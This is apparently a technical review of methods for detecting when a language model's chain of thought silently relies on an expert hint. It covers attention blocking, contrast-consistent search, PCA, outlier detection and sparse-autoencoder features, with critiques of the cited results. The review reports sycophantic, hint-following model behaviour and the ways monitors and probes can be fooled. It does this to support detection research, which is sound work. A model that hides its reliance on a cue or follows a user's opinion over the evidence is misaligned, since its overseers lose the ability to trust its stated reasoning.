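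ATLAS measures attention from the last token of the prompt to the first token of each person's description, averaged over heads. It picks the three layers that attend most to the preferred choice, then reduces that attention until the preference ratio b between the two choices is as close to 1 as possible. Adiga and colleagues score the result as the average of exp(1 − b), so a balanced answer scores 1 and a two-to-one preference scores 0.37. On questions about age, the score rose from 0.309 to 0.746 for GPT-J and from 0.399 to 0.514 for LLaMA 3.

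The improvement alone is weak evidence, because ATLAS tunes the reduction for each prompt using the same ratio it is supposed to improve. A comparison on GPT-J is better evidence, since reducing attention in the selected layers helped more than reducing it in randomly chosen ones. Attention in those layers clearly affects the answer, but it may do so only at the last step, when the model copies the name it has already chosen, as the late heads did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Adiga and colleagues first tried picking layers by the difference in attention between the two people, but this reduced bias less than picking the layers that attended most to the preferred person, as we would expect if the selected layers mostly write out the answer. Reducing attention to the word "grandfather" would probably make "grandfather" a less likely answer even if the passage gave a good reason to choose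 him.

An earlier method, *UniBias* (2024), removes the attention heads and feed-forward vectors it identifies as biased. It improved results on 12 language datasets and made models less sensitive to the wording and layout of the prompt. Like ATLAS, it corrects a model, and better average results don't show which individual answers depended on a bias.

### Blocking attention to the hint

We can test whether the hint causally affects the answer by preventing later tokens from attending to it. Before each attention head converts its scores into weights, we set the scores for the hint's tokens to minus infinity. Their weights become zero, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1. If the answer changes from D back to B, it depended on information that later tokens would have taken from the hint's positions.

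If we block every later token from attending to the hint in every layer and let the model write its reasoning again, we have more or less deleted the hint. The test then takes as much compute as rerunning the model without the hint and gives the same information. The block must also cover the rest of the prompt. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's prompts, an instruction to think step by step follows the expert's remark, and the tokens of that instruction can attend to the hint and carry its information to later tokens.

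Blocking becomes more useful than deletion when we apply it to some tokens and not others:

| Tokens that can't read the hint | Reasoning | If the answer reverts |
|---|---|---|
| All later tokens | Written again | The answer relied on the hint |
| All later tokens | Original words kept | The words alone don't support the hinted answer |
| Only the answer tokens | Original words kept | The model took something from the hint as it answered |
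| Only the reasoning tokens and the rest of the prompt | Written again | The hint worked through the reasoning |

Deleting the hint works for the tests in the top two rows, but not for the others, because it removes the hint for every token. Blocking can also be limited to single layers or heads. For example, we could block the hint only in layers 12 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B to see whether a chain of thought uses the same early route that Chen and colleagues found for direct answers.

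When only the answer tokens are blocked from attending to the hint, an unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the reasoning tokens attended to the hint earlier and both their words and their activations may still contain it. Suppose answer D has a probability of 0.97 normally, 0.96 when only the answer tokens are blocked, and 0.10 when the model writes new reasoning without access to the hint. The drop to 0.96 would suggest that the hint hardly mattered, but the drop to 0.10 shows that the answer depended on it.

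Blocking may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the hint, since its training never included tokens whose effects it could see but which it couldn't attend to. Bogdan and colleagues, who acknowledge this problem, blocked all attention to one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The changes correlated with their resampling results in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. We shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because blocking captures only direct effects while resampling also captures indirect ones. Still, these correlations are too low to rely on the result of blocking a single sentence. A simple control would be to block other stretches of eight tokens in the prompt and check that the answer stays the same.

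No published experiment seems to have blocked attention to a hint and checked whether the chain of thought still reaches the hinted answer. The closest is probably Chen and colleagues' experiment, which removed the attention heads that carried the user's opinion. In Llama, removing a small set of heads eliminated most of the sycophantic answers and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, sycophancy depended on more heads. Removing a head also removes the information it carries from other tokens, so this test is less precise than blocking attention to the hint's tokens.

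### Attention scores against probes

No published study appears to compare attention scores with supervised probes on motivated and aligned cases. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared their probes with a monitor that read the text, and Angdembay and colleagues did not include attention among the detectors they audited.

In the nearest comparison, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested whether attention entropy, which measures how evenly the last token spreads its attention, could detect false statements. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 on three models, while probes reached at least 0.997. There are reasons to doubt that entropy's result would carry over to reliance on a hint, though it would be excellent for a score that takes no training. The study used the best of three layers, and choosing that layer requires labels. Entropy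 also tends to rise with the length of the text, so it may partly measure length. Finally, the true and false examples may have been easy to tell apart, since the probes scored so close to 1.

Motivated and aligned responses would probably be harder to tell apart. The share of attention on the hint could still separate them to some extent if models attend to a hint more when they are unsure of the answer, but it would then partly measure the difficulty of the question. The same concern applies to the probes.

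## Unsupervised directions, clusters and outliers in activations

A supervised probe takes the whole activation vector as input and uses labels to choose a direction in it. A detector without labels could use the same vector but would need another way to choose the direction. It could search for one that satisfies a logical rule, or use the one along which activations vary most. It could also ignore directions and flag any activation that is unlike those from ordinary prompts.

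### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which answers yes-or-no questions from a model's activations without training on correct answers. It relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS is designed to find truth, not motivated reasoning, but if it worked on a model that had just argued for one answer, it might reveal that the activations favoured another.

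The method turns each question into a contrast pair of texts. For "Does Jupiter have a shorter day than Saturn?", one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". We run the model on both texts and save the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

One of the two texts is true, which is the difference we want, but they also end in different words. To remove the effect of the last word, CCS subtracts an average from each activation:

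φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average over all the texts ending in "Yes", and μ⁻ is the average over those ending in "No". A linear probe then converts each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ or p⁻. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. The confidence term prevents a probe from reaching zero loss by assigning 0.5 to everything, since it raises the loss for doing so to 0.25. CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get 0.85, so it predicts "Yes".

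If the probe had given 0.2 and 0.9 instead, the loss would still be 0.05, but the prediction would be 0.15. The loss therefore doesn't identify which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one.

Across ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. These averages exclude one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. CCS also seemed to withstand misleading prompts. When a list of absurd answers preceded the question, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But Burns and colleagues found that a list of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers.

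Even a perfect truth probe would miss some motivated reasoning. If a hint makes a model switch from a wrong answer to the right one, the new answer agrees with the probe. The probe would also flag a model that misstated what it knew for a reason unrelated to the hint.

### Subtracting the unhinted activation

To study a hint directly, we can compare the same question with and without it. For question i, the difference is

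dᵢ = h(question i with the hint) − h(question i alone)

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt. Subtraction removes much of what the two prompts share, such as the topic. It also takes little compute, because the model only has to read the prompts and doesn't need to write any reasoning.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for structure in these differences. It subtracts their average, d̄, and finds the unit vector v that maximises the variance

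(1/N) Σ [v · (dᵢ − d̄)]²

This v is the top principal component. Each later component maximises the remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. Clustering methods such as k-means instead sort the differences into groups, each centred on its own average. Neither approach uses labels for motivated reasoning or favours reliance on the hint over other sources of variation.

Every hinted prompt contains an expert's remark, whether or not the model will follow it, so d̄ should mostly represent the presence of that remark. PCA subtracts d̄. The remaining differences still include which option the expert named, which probably varies a lot. Suppose the option's letter moves the activation by +3 or −3 along one direction, and reliance on the hint moves it by +1 or −1 along another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the top component follows the letter and accounts for 90% of the total. Two-way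 clustering also sorts the prompts by letter. If the model follows hints for both letters equally often, the resulting detector has an AUROC of 0.5 for reliance.

In this invented example, reliance on the hint is the next component down. In a real model it could be the fifth or the fiftieth, or spread over many. Taking ten components from each of 32 layers gives 320 candidates, and we would need labelled cases to find the best one. We could keep the hinted letter constant by using only hints that favour D, but the top component might then track the question's difficulty or the wording of option D.

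Activation differences taken after the reasoning should usually be larger in motivated cases, where the two runs end on different letters, than in aligned cases, where they end on the same one. But anyone with both runs can compare the answers directly, so the activation difference is useful only if the direction also works on single responses, or on tasks such as essays, where answers are hard to compare.

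### Other features satisfy the same loss

CCS has the same problem, even though its loss rewards logical consistency and not just high variance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the expert said "Yes", let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for the expert's opinion therefore achieves a perfect loss, as does a probe for whether the question has an even number of words.

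The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. One closely resembles the expert hint. They gave the model film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after the review it added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Logistic regression with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations did contain it.

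The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned model, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result. Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the methods may not have found anything like a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each text in a contrast pair ended with "positive" or "negative", so the direction might only encode whether that word matched the one in Alice's remark.

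Either way, the methods had detected the presence of a hint. Alice's remark was in every prompt, and the experiment did not measure whether it changed the model's answer. Someone using CCS to learn what a model thought before an expert swayed it might get the expert's opinion instead.

### Cluster normalisation

Alice's opinion is the same in both texts of a pair, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that it survives because models also encode combinations of features, such as whether two words match. Whether Alice's word matches the last word does change within a pair.

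They also explain why CCS tends to pick whichever such feature is strongest. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two normalised activations along some direction. Both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The squared terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance in the differences therefore tends to have a low CCS loss. This fits the results of Burns and colleagues, who got 70.1% accuracy from the top principal component of the differences, about one point below CCS.

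Laurito and colleagues try to remove the distracting feature before training. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the truth of the statement and leave whatever the texts share, including Alice's opinion. They cluster these averages, then normalise the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. If the clusters separate reviews Alice liked from those she disliked, then whether the label matches her opinion is constant within each normalised group, and subtracting the group's average removes that feature.

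They tested this on Mistral-7B with Alice's opinions and with pairs of random words added to the prompts. These are the accuracies for the sentiment of the review:

| Method | Random words added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
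| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The improvement is large in three of the four comparisons, but the problem was milder to begin with than Farquhar and colleagues had found, since only a few of the ordinary CCS probes on Mistral-7B predicted Alice's opinion. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the prompt only explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies, and nearly half of the CCS probes predicted those answers. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result on three other models.

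Cluster normalisation also doesn't separate a model's knowledge from the answers it would give in character. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, CCS accuracy on a set of tricky claims rose from 0.66 to 0.76 without cluster normalisation and from 0.65 to 0.76 with it. A hint could likewise change which view the model represents, and a truth probe would then detect the changed view.

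The idea might be more useful on the differences between hinted and unhinted prompts. We know which letter each hint favours, so we could subtract each letter's average without clustering. This would remove the letter's average effect and might bring reliance closer to the top component. It would not remove the effect of question difficulty, which may already account for some of the supervised probe's success.

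### How stable these probes are

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, presented at the conference AAAI, tested CCS on 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, for example "Women are effective leaders in many fields" with "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts, and a CCS probe gives each text a probability. One of their measures, the contradiction index, multiplies the probabilities that should not both be high:

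CI = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

A probe that assigns probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14 to "Yes" and 0.08 and 0.86 to "No" has an index of about 0.20, which indicates that it is fairly coherent. If all four probabilities were 0.5, the index would be 0.5.

The CCS probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in only 28% of layers in models with at least two billion parameters, and in 1.6% of layers in smaller models. So someone who picked a layer without labels would usually get a poor probe. The test is somewhat unfair to CCS, because a model may not represent every harmful statement as false.

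In the layers where the probes worked, the larger models' measures hardly changed between two ways of writing the pairs, but they changed by about 0.3 when Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This suggests that the probes respond to the meaning of negation and not merely to an extra word. But the analysis excluded models whose accuracy stayed below 62.5% in every group of layers, and that selection required labels.

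### SteerFair and biases we can describe

If we can state a bias as a simple rule, we can construct examples that follow it. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for option-order bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a list. Its method, SteerFair, takes unlabelled questions and gives each one the first option as its answer, whether or not that option is correct. It then does the same for every other position.

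For each position, SteerFair runs PCA on the outputs of each attention head and keeps the top component. It then removes the overlap between the components for different positions and combines them into one bias direction per head. When the model answers a new question, SteerFair subtracts a multiple of each selected head's bias direction from that head's output. It is unclear why this works, because standard PCA first subtracts the average, which discards whatever the examples for one position have in common.

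Adila and colleagues tested three models that take both images and text. They compared SteerFair with Inference-Time Intervention, a supervised steering method, trained on 100 or 500 labels. The table averages their results for three models on two benchmarks, with the spread measured as the standard deviation across option orders:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Spread across option orders |
|---|---|---|
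| No steering | 59.1% | 15.6 points |
| Supervised, 100 labels | 57.1% | 17.2 points |
| Supervised, 500 labels | 58.0% | 11.9 points |
| SteerFair | 59.2% | 6.4 points |

The abstract says that SteerFair beats the 100-label baseline by 10.86 accuracy points, but this figure is the average reduction in spread, from 17.2 to 6.4 points. Mean accuracy is only about two points higher than the baseline's and practically the same as with no steering. The smaller spread is still a good result for reducing order bias. The comparison would be more relevant to motivated reasoning if the baseline had learned from labels for the bias, but methods like the baseline usually steer towards a desirable trait such as factual correctness.

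Like UniBias, SteerFair corrects a model without identifying which of its answers depended on the bias, and its experiments included no hints or motivated cases. We could try to adapt the method by writing prompts in which the answer always follows the expert, then scoring each response by its position along the resulting direction. But aligned responses also end on the expert's answer, so they would probably score just as high as motivated ones.

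### Directions inside a biased judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring reliance. It studies language models that grade answers from 1 to 10 when the input includes cues that should not affect the grade, such as the negative cue "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". Across nine benchmarks, negative cues of this type lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by an average of 1.56 points. The models normally gave a score without writing any reasoning.

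Xu and colleagues subtracted the activation for the original answer from the activation for the same answer with the cue. They estimate that each type of bias occupies three to five directions in layer 25 of Llama. They then steered along the main direction to test whether it affects the score. Adding it to an answer without a cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from an answer with a cue brought the score back close to the original. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The matching direction had two to two and a half times the effect of directions from another type of bias, so the types seem to share part of their representation.

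This is good evidence that the directions can change a score, but the method needs more than unlabelled activations. Xu and colleagues fitted the directions only on pairs where the score had moved the expected way by a threshold of two points. They could select these pairs from the judge's own scores, without human labels, but checking whether the cue changed the score repeats the paired test. Some of their methods for estimating the direction also train a classifier to separate answers with cues from answers without them.

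In their results, cues were much easier to detect than their effect on the judge's score. When they plotted Llama's activations in two dimensions, most answers with a cue lay far from those without one, whether the cue was flattering or damaging, but this separation didn't correspond to the score. Detectors distinguished original answers from negatively altered ones with an AUROC of about 0.97. For predicting whether the judge would lower its score by at least a point, logistic regression on the bias directions reached 0.82 on three benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read the text.

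The figure of 0.82 comes from a supervised predictor trained on whether scores fell, and it may overstate how well the predictor detects reliance on the cue. If the fairly scored group included answers with no cue, some of the predictor's accuracy could have come from detecting the cue itself. A stricter test would compare only answers that contain the same cue, some of which lost points and some of which didn't.

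### Distance from normal activations

Outlier detection doesn't need examples of the bias at all. It starts from a trusted set of ordinary responses and measures how unusual a new activation x is. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average trusted activation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, both averaging 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. The point (3, 0) then has a Mahalanobis distance of 3 from the average, and (0, 10) has a distance of 2. So (3, 0) is more unusual, even though its Euclidean distance from the average is smaller.

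Estimating Σ is hard with real activations. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, we need more than 4,096 trusted examples for the estimate to have an inverse, unless we first reduce the number of dimensions or adjust the matrix.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests this approach on models trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to use a faulty shortcut when it names Bob. A detector learns what is normal from Alice's easy questions, with no examples of Bob, and must then distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones.

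A detector can do well on this test just by noticing that the name isn't Alice. To prevent that, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for which the model should answer correctly and 16 for which it should use the shortcut. The trusted set contained four of the correct-answer names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve of the shortcut names. With this change, detection on Mistral 7B was no better on any task except modular addition, and it was often much worse. Some of the detectors' earlier success had therefore come from recognising a name in the prompt, which is another form of hint presence.

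One of the better detectors combined the Mahalanobis distance with the directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It needs a set of unlabelled test responses that already includes the unusual ones. No detector worked on every model and task. On Llama's tasks other than arithmetic, average scores were all below 0.8 and often close to chance. These averages leave out tasks on which the models never learned the shortcut.

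The scores stayed high on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer. These questions resemble aligned cases, because changing the name would not change the answer. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.926 on these questions and 0.964 on those where Alice and Bob would disagree. On Llama, the figures were 0.806 and 0.766. The high scores could mean that the detector picked up the shortcut even where the shortcut happened to give the right answer, or that it still picked up Bob-like names as a group, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

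For motivated reasoning, a trusted set made up only of responses to questions without hints would make every hinted prompt look unusual, including those where the model resists the hint. Adding harmless remarks about experts to the trusted prompts might help, since mentioning an expert would no longer be unusual in itself. Adding hints that had no effect on the answer would probably help more, but we can find those only by running the paired test. The trusted questions also need to be about as hard as the new ones, or the detector may flag differences in difficulty. In two of the tasks Johnston and colleagues used, nearly all the trusted answers were "true" and nearly all the test answers were "false", so even the normal test cases differed sharply from the trusted ones.

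### Signs, layers and other remaining choices

None of these papers tested its method on motivated and aligned cases. Anyone who did so would still have to make several choices that labels normally settle:

| Method | What it assumes | Where labels or known outcomes may enter |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Each question has two opposite answers, and truth is the strongest feature that differs between them | Sign and layer |
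| Cluster normalisation | The clusters match the distracting feature, and averaging a pair removes its truth | Sign and layer |
| PCA on hinted and unhinted prompts | We know the hint and can delete it, and reliance causes a lot of variation | Component, sign and layer |
| SteerFair | We can state the bias as a rule | Steering strength and number of heads |
| Judge directions from Xu and colleagues | We can add the cue without changing the answer's content | Choice of pairs and training of the predictor |
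| Outlier detection | The trusted set contains few motivated cases and otherwise resembles the new data | Choice of layer and score |

Outlier detection has no sign ambiguity, because a larger distance always means a more unusual activation. It can also take its threshold from the trusted set, for example by flagging any activation whose distance is beyond that set's 95th percentile. But a response can have unusual activations for reasons other than motivated reasoning.

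Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell, without labels, which side of the CCS direction is true and which is false. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The side that the joined statement falls on is then the false side, provided the model handles such combinations correctly. There is no obvious equivalent for reliance on a hint, because we can't join two responses with "and" to make one that must be unmotivated.

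A few labelled cases can determine the sign instead, if the detector is reasonably accurate. With eleven cases and a detector that is right 70% of the time, choosing the sign that matches most of the labels is correct about 92% of the time. If the detector is right only 60% of the time, this falls to about 75%.

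## Sparse features and traced circuits

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much activations vary along them, so a weak effect such as reliance on a hint can end up far down the list. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into thousands of directions, called features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as flattery or a mention of a professor. If a feature tracked reliance on a hint, we could find it by reading the features' descriptions, without labelled cases.

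### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained one on the reasoning of a small DeepSeek model. In slightly simplified form, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation, and z lists how active each feature is. ReLU turns negative values into zeros. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, and the reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activity. Training minimises

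L = ‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty of λ for each active feature. Many sparse autoencoders penalize the sum of the activities instead, and others keep only the k most active features.

Suppose an activation is (2, 2.2), λ is 0.1, and the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first two features together can rebuild the activation exactly, at a loss of 0.2. The third alone, with an activity of 2.1, leaves an error of 0.02, for a loss of 0.12. Minimising the loss therefore selects the third feature, which rebuilds the activation as (2.1, 2.1) and removes the difference between 2 and 2.2. If a hint caused that difference, a detector that reads only the features can't recover it.

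None of this requires labels. Zhang and colleagues used 500 maths questions, recorded the activation at the line break after each reasoning step, and trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on those activations. Autoencoders trained on general text are often much larger.

We can measure how much a reconstruction loses by substituting it for the real activation and running the rest of the model. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use this substitution to calculate an upper bound on the original model's prediction error. They obtained informative bounds for three models, but only in the sense that the bounds were lower than the error from guessing uniformly among all tokens. In Llama-3-8B, later layers gave tighter bounds. The bounds also concern average text, so a reconstruction could pass this test and still lose whatever separates motivated responses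 from aligned ones. They do not address whether people can interpret the individual features.

### Choosing features by description or by contrast

A feature initially has only a number in a list, with no description. To describe it, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model write a short label for what the passages share. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many of these labels. A label summarises where the feature was active in a sample of text, which may be quite different from what the model being studied uses it for.

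One way to build a detector is to search the feature descriptions for a word such as "sycophantic" and track the matching features. This requires no labelled cases of motivated reasoning, but it depends on the descriptions being accurate and on the relevant feature's description containing the search term.

The alternative is to compare two groups of texts and keep the features whose activity differs most. Zhang and colleagues did this after training their features without supervision. They had GPT-5 sort the reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and everything else, then used those labels to find the features most active on each kind of step, so the selection was supervised.

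Sometimes the prompt alone determines the group labels. For example, *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2025) compared maths problems that a model solved with and without a chain of thought. Copying a small set of features from the runs with a chain of thought into the runs without one made the correct answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. For motivated and aligned cases, though, the labels have to come from the paired test, as they did for Mirtaheri and Belkin.

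Comparing many features across two groups of responses also makes false discoveries easy. Suppose we compare 100 motivated responses with 100 aligned ones, and none of 16,384 features is related to reliance on the hint. If the features vary independently, the best one will still typically reach an AUROC of about 0.66 on those responses. Testing that feature on a fresh set of labelled cases would expose the mistake.

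### Tracking sycophancy features through the reasoning

Feng and colleagues supplemented their tuned-lens curves by searching Neuronpedia's feature descriptions for "sycophantic". They aimed to take the 50 closest features for each of their three open models, at one layer per model. They then divided each chain of thought into 100 parts and summed each feature's activity in every part.

They compared 50 responses in which the direct answer followed the hint and reasoning corrected it with 50 in which the answer after reasoning followed the hint. In the corrected responses, the features were typically active early, and their activation fell sharply within the first half of the reasoning. In the other responses, the features faded less, and some grew stronger towards the end.

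This fits the tuned-lens results, but the features are a weak point. Qwen's list includes the reasonable matches "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery", but also "leadership", "politics" and "power struggles". Llama's list is worse, with entries such as "Democratic", "presidential", "fans" and "cultural", and its closest match to sycophancy is "receiving compliments". A search by description always returns the nearest matches, even when no feature for the concept exists.

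The questions' subject matter might explain part of the difference. The models followed hints more often on questions without a correct answer, many of which were moral dilemmas about friends and family. If more of the responses that followed the hint were answers to these dilemmas, features for "friendship" and "respect" would stay active because of the topic. Feng and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups by type of question.

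Feng and colleagues also rescaled each feature's curve separately. This removes the absolute level of activity, which we would need to set a threshold for a single response. They call the analysis illustrative and don't offer it as independent evidence, which seems right.

### BiasLens

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, BiasLens, that uses sparse features to look for biased associations in the model as a whole. For example, it can test whether a model links "doctor" more closely to "male" than to "female".

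For each of these concepts, GPT-4o writes sentences about it, and a linear classifier at every layer learns to tell them from random web text. BiasLens then gives the model a neutral prompt and pushes its activations along the classifiers' directions until each classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder converts the last layer's activations, before and after the push, into features. The difference between the two rescaled lists of features becomes the concept's vector, C. The bias score is

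S = |cos(C_doctor, C_male) − cos(C_doctor, C_female)|

If the two similarities are 0.42 and 0.30, the score is 0.12. The score is an absolute value, so it would be the same if the numbers were swapped and does not show the direction of the bias.

Gao and colleagues compared BiasLens with six standard measures. The first four in the table use film and restaurant reviews. They test, for instance, whether a model classifies the sentiment of reviews better when the reviews mention food. The last two concern gender and occupations. These are the rank correlations with BiasLens:

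| Standard measure | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in F1 score | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Sentence similarity (SEAT) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

The abstract reports correlations above 0.85, but only four of these eighteen reach that level. The four review-based measures cover six concepts each, and with six concepts a random ordering would reach a correlation of 0.71 about 7% of the time. On Llama, though, neither BiasLens nor any other score could have agreed with every measure, because two of them, the difference in F1 score and individual fairness, have a correlation of −0.83 with each other.

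The method needs labels for whether a sentence is about a concept, which GPT-4o's sentences provide automatically, but not for whether an answer is biased. This makes it easy to try unusual combinations, such as how differently a model links surgery to public and to private health insurance. That comparison scored 0.113 on Gemma 2 2B, close to the medical table's highest score of 0.117, for pain and gender. The score compares concept vectors, and the model made no diagnosis, so Gao and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they conclude that insurance status can bias a model's diagnoses.

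BiasLens could suggest details to test, but it can't determine whether a particular answer depended on any of them. Its strongest associations might make a better starting list than the guesses Arcuschin and colleagues got from a language model.

### Features that follow cue words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection to features chosen by contrasting reasoning text with other text. The two differ in vocabulary as well as content, and reasoning text contains more phrases like "Wait" and "Let's break down". A feature that responds only to such phrases would separate the two kinds of text very well, and researchers could easily mistake it for a feature of reasoning.

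Part of their argument is mathematical. They assume that the directions are at right angles and of unit length. If an autoencoder penalizes each unit of activity by λ, the best code shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose reasoning adds a component of length 1 along a "Wait" direction and another of length 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions, so that each of those gets 0.1. If λ/2 is 0.2, the "Wait" component shrinks to 0.8 and the other hundred become zero. The autoencoder therefore keeps the cue word and loses the varied component, although both were equally large.

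This is an idealised model, so Ma and colleagues also ran experiments on six language models, in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d, which is the difference between a feature's average activity on reasoning and on ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation of that activity.

They then took the words or short phrases on which each feature was most active and inserted a few into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination, became measurably more active. That range includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. For the three main models, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8).

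Ma and colleagues ran a second test on 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. In up to ten rounds per feature, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected, then wrote ordinary passages meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. They classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "We are given" or "I need to figure out".

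This second test is very strict, since a capable adversary with ten attempts could probably find counterexamples to many useful detectors. Running the same search on an ordinary supervised probe would help us judge how strict it is. A steering experiment adds little evidence for reasoning features. The abstract describes its effects as minimal, although amplifying one feature cut accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%. That drop is weak evidence too, because steering a model strongly in almost any direction can damage it.

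Zhang and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They averaged the features that were most active during reflection and removed that direction from the model's activations at each reasoning step. The model then checked its work less often, and amplifying the direction made it check more. Ma and colleagues explain results of this kind differently. If a feature stands for the word "Wait", amplifying it makes the model write "Wait", and the model then continues as it usually would after that word. Reading features at the line break instead of at the word itself doesn't fully avoid this problem, because attention can carry information about the sentence's words to the line break.

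Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. They accept that many features together might represent reasoning, or that one feature might respond to both a cue word and the reasoning around it.

For motivated reasoning, we already know of at least one such cue word. Macar and colleagues found that "Wait" appears less often in hinted reasoning. If we compared hinted with unhinted responses, a feature for the word "Wait" could rank near the top and look like a detector of motivated reasoning. Removing responses that mention the hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin do, wouldn't prevent this, because "Wait" doesn't mention the hint. We could adapt the two tests from Ma and colleagues by adding or deleting "Wait" in aligned responses and by paraphrasing motivated ones, then checking whether the feature's activity changes.

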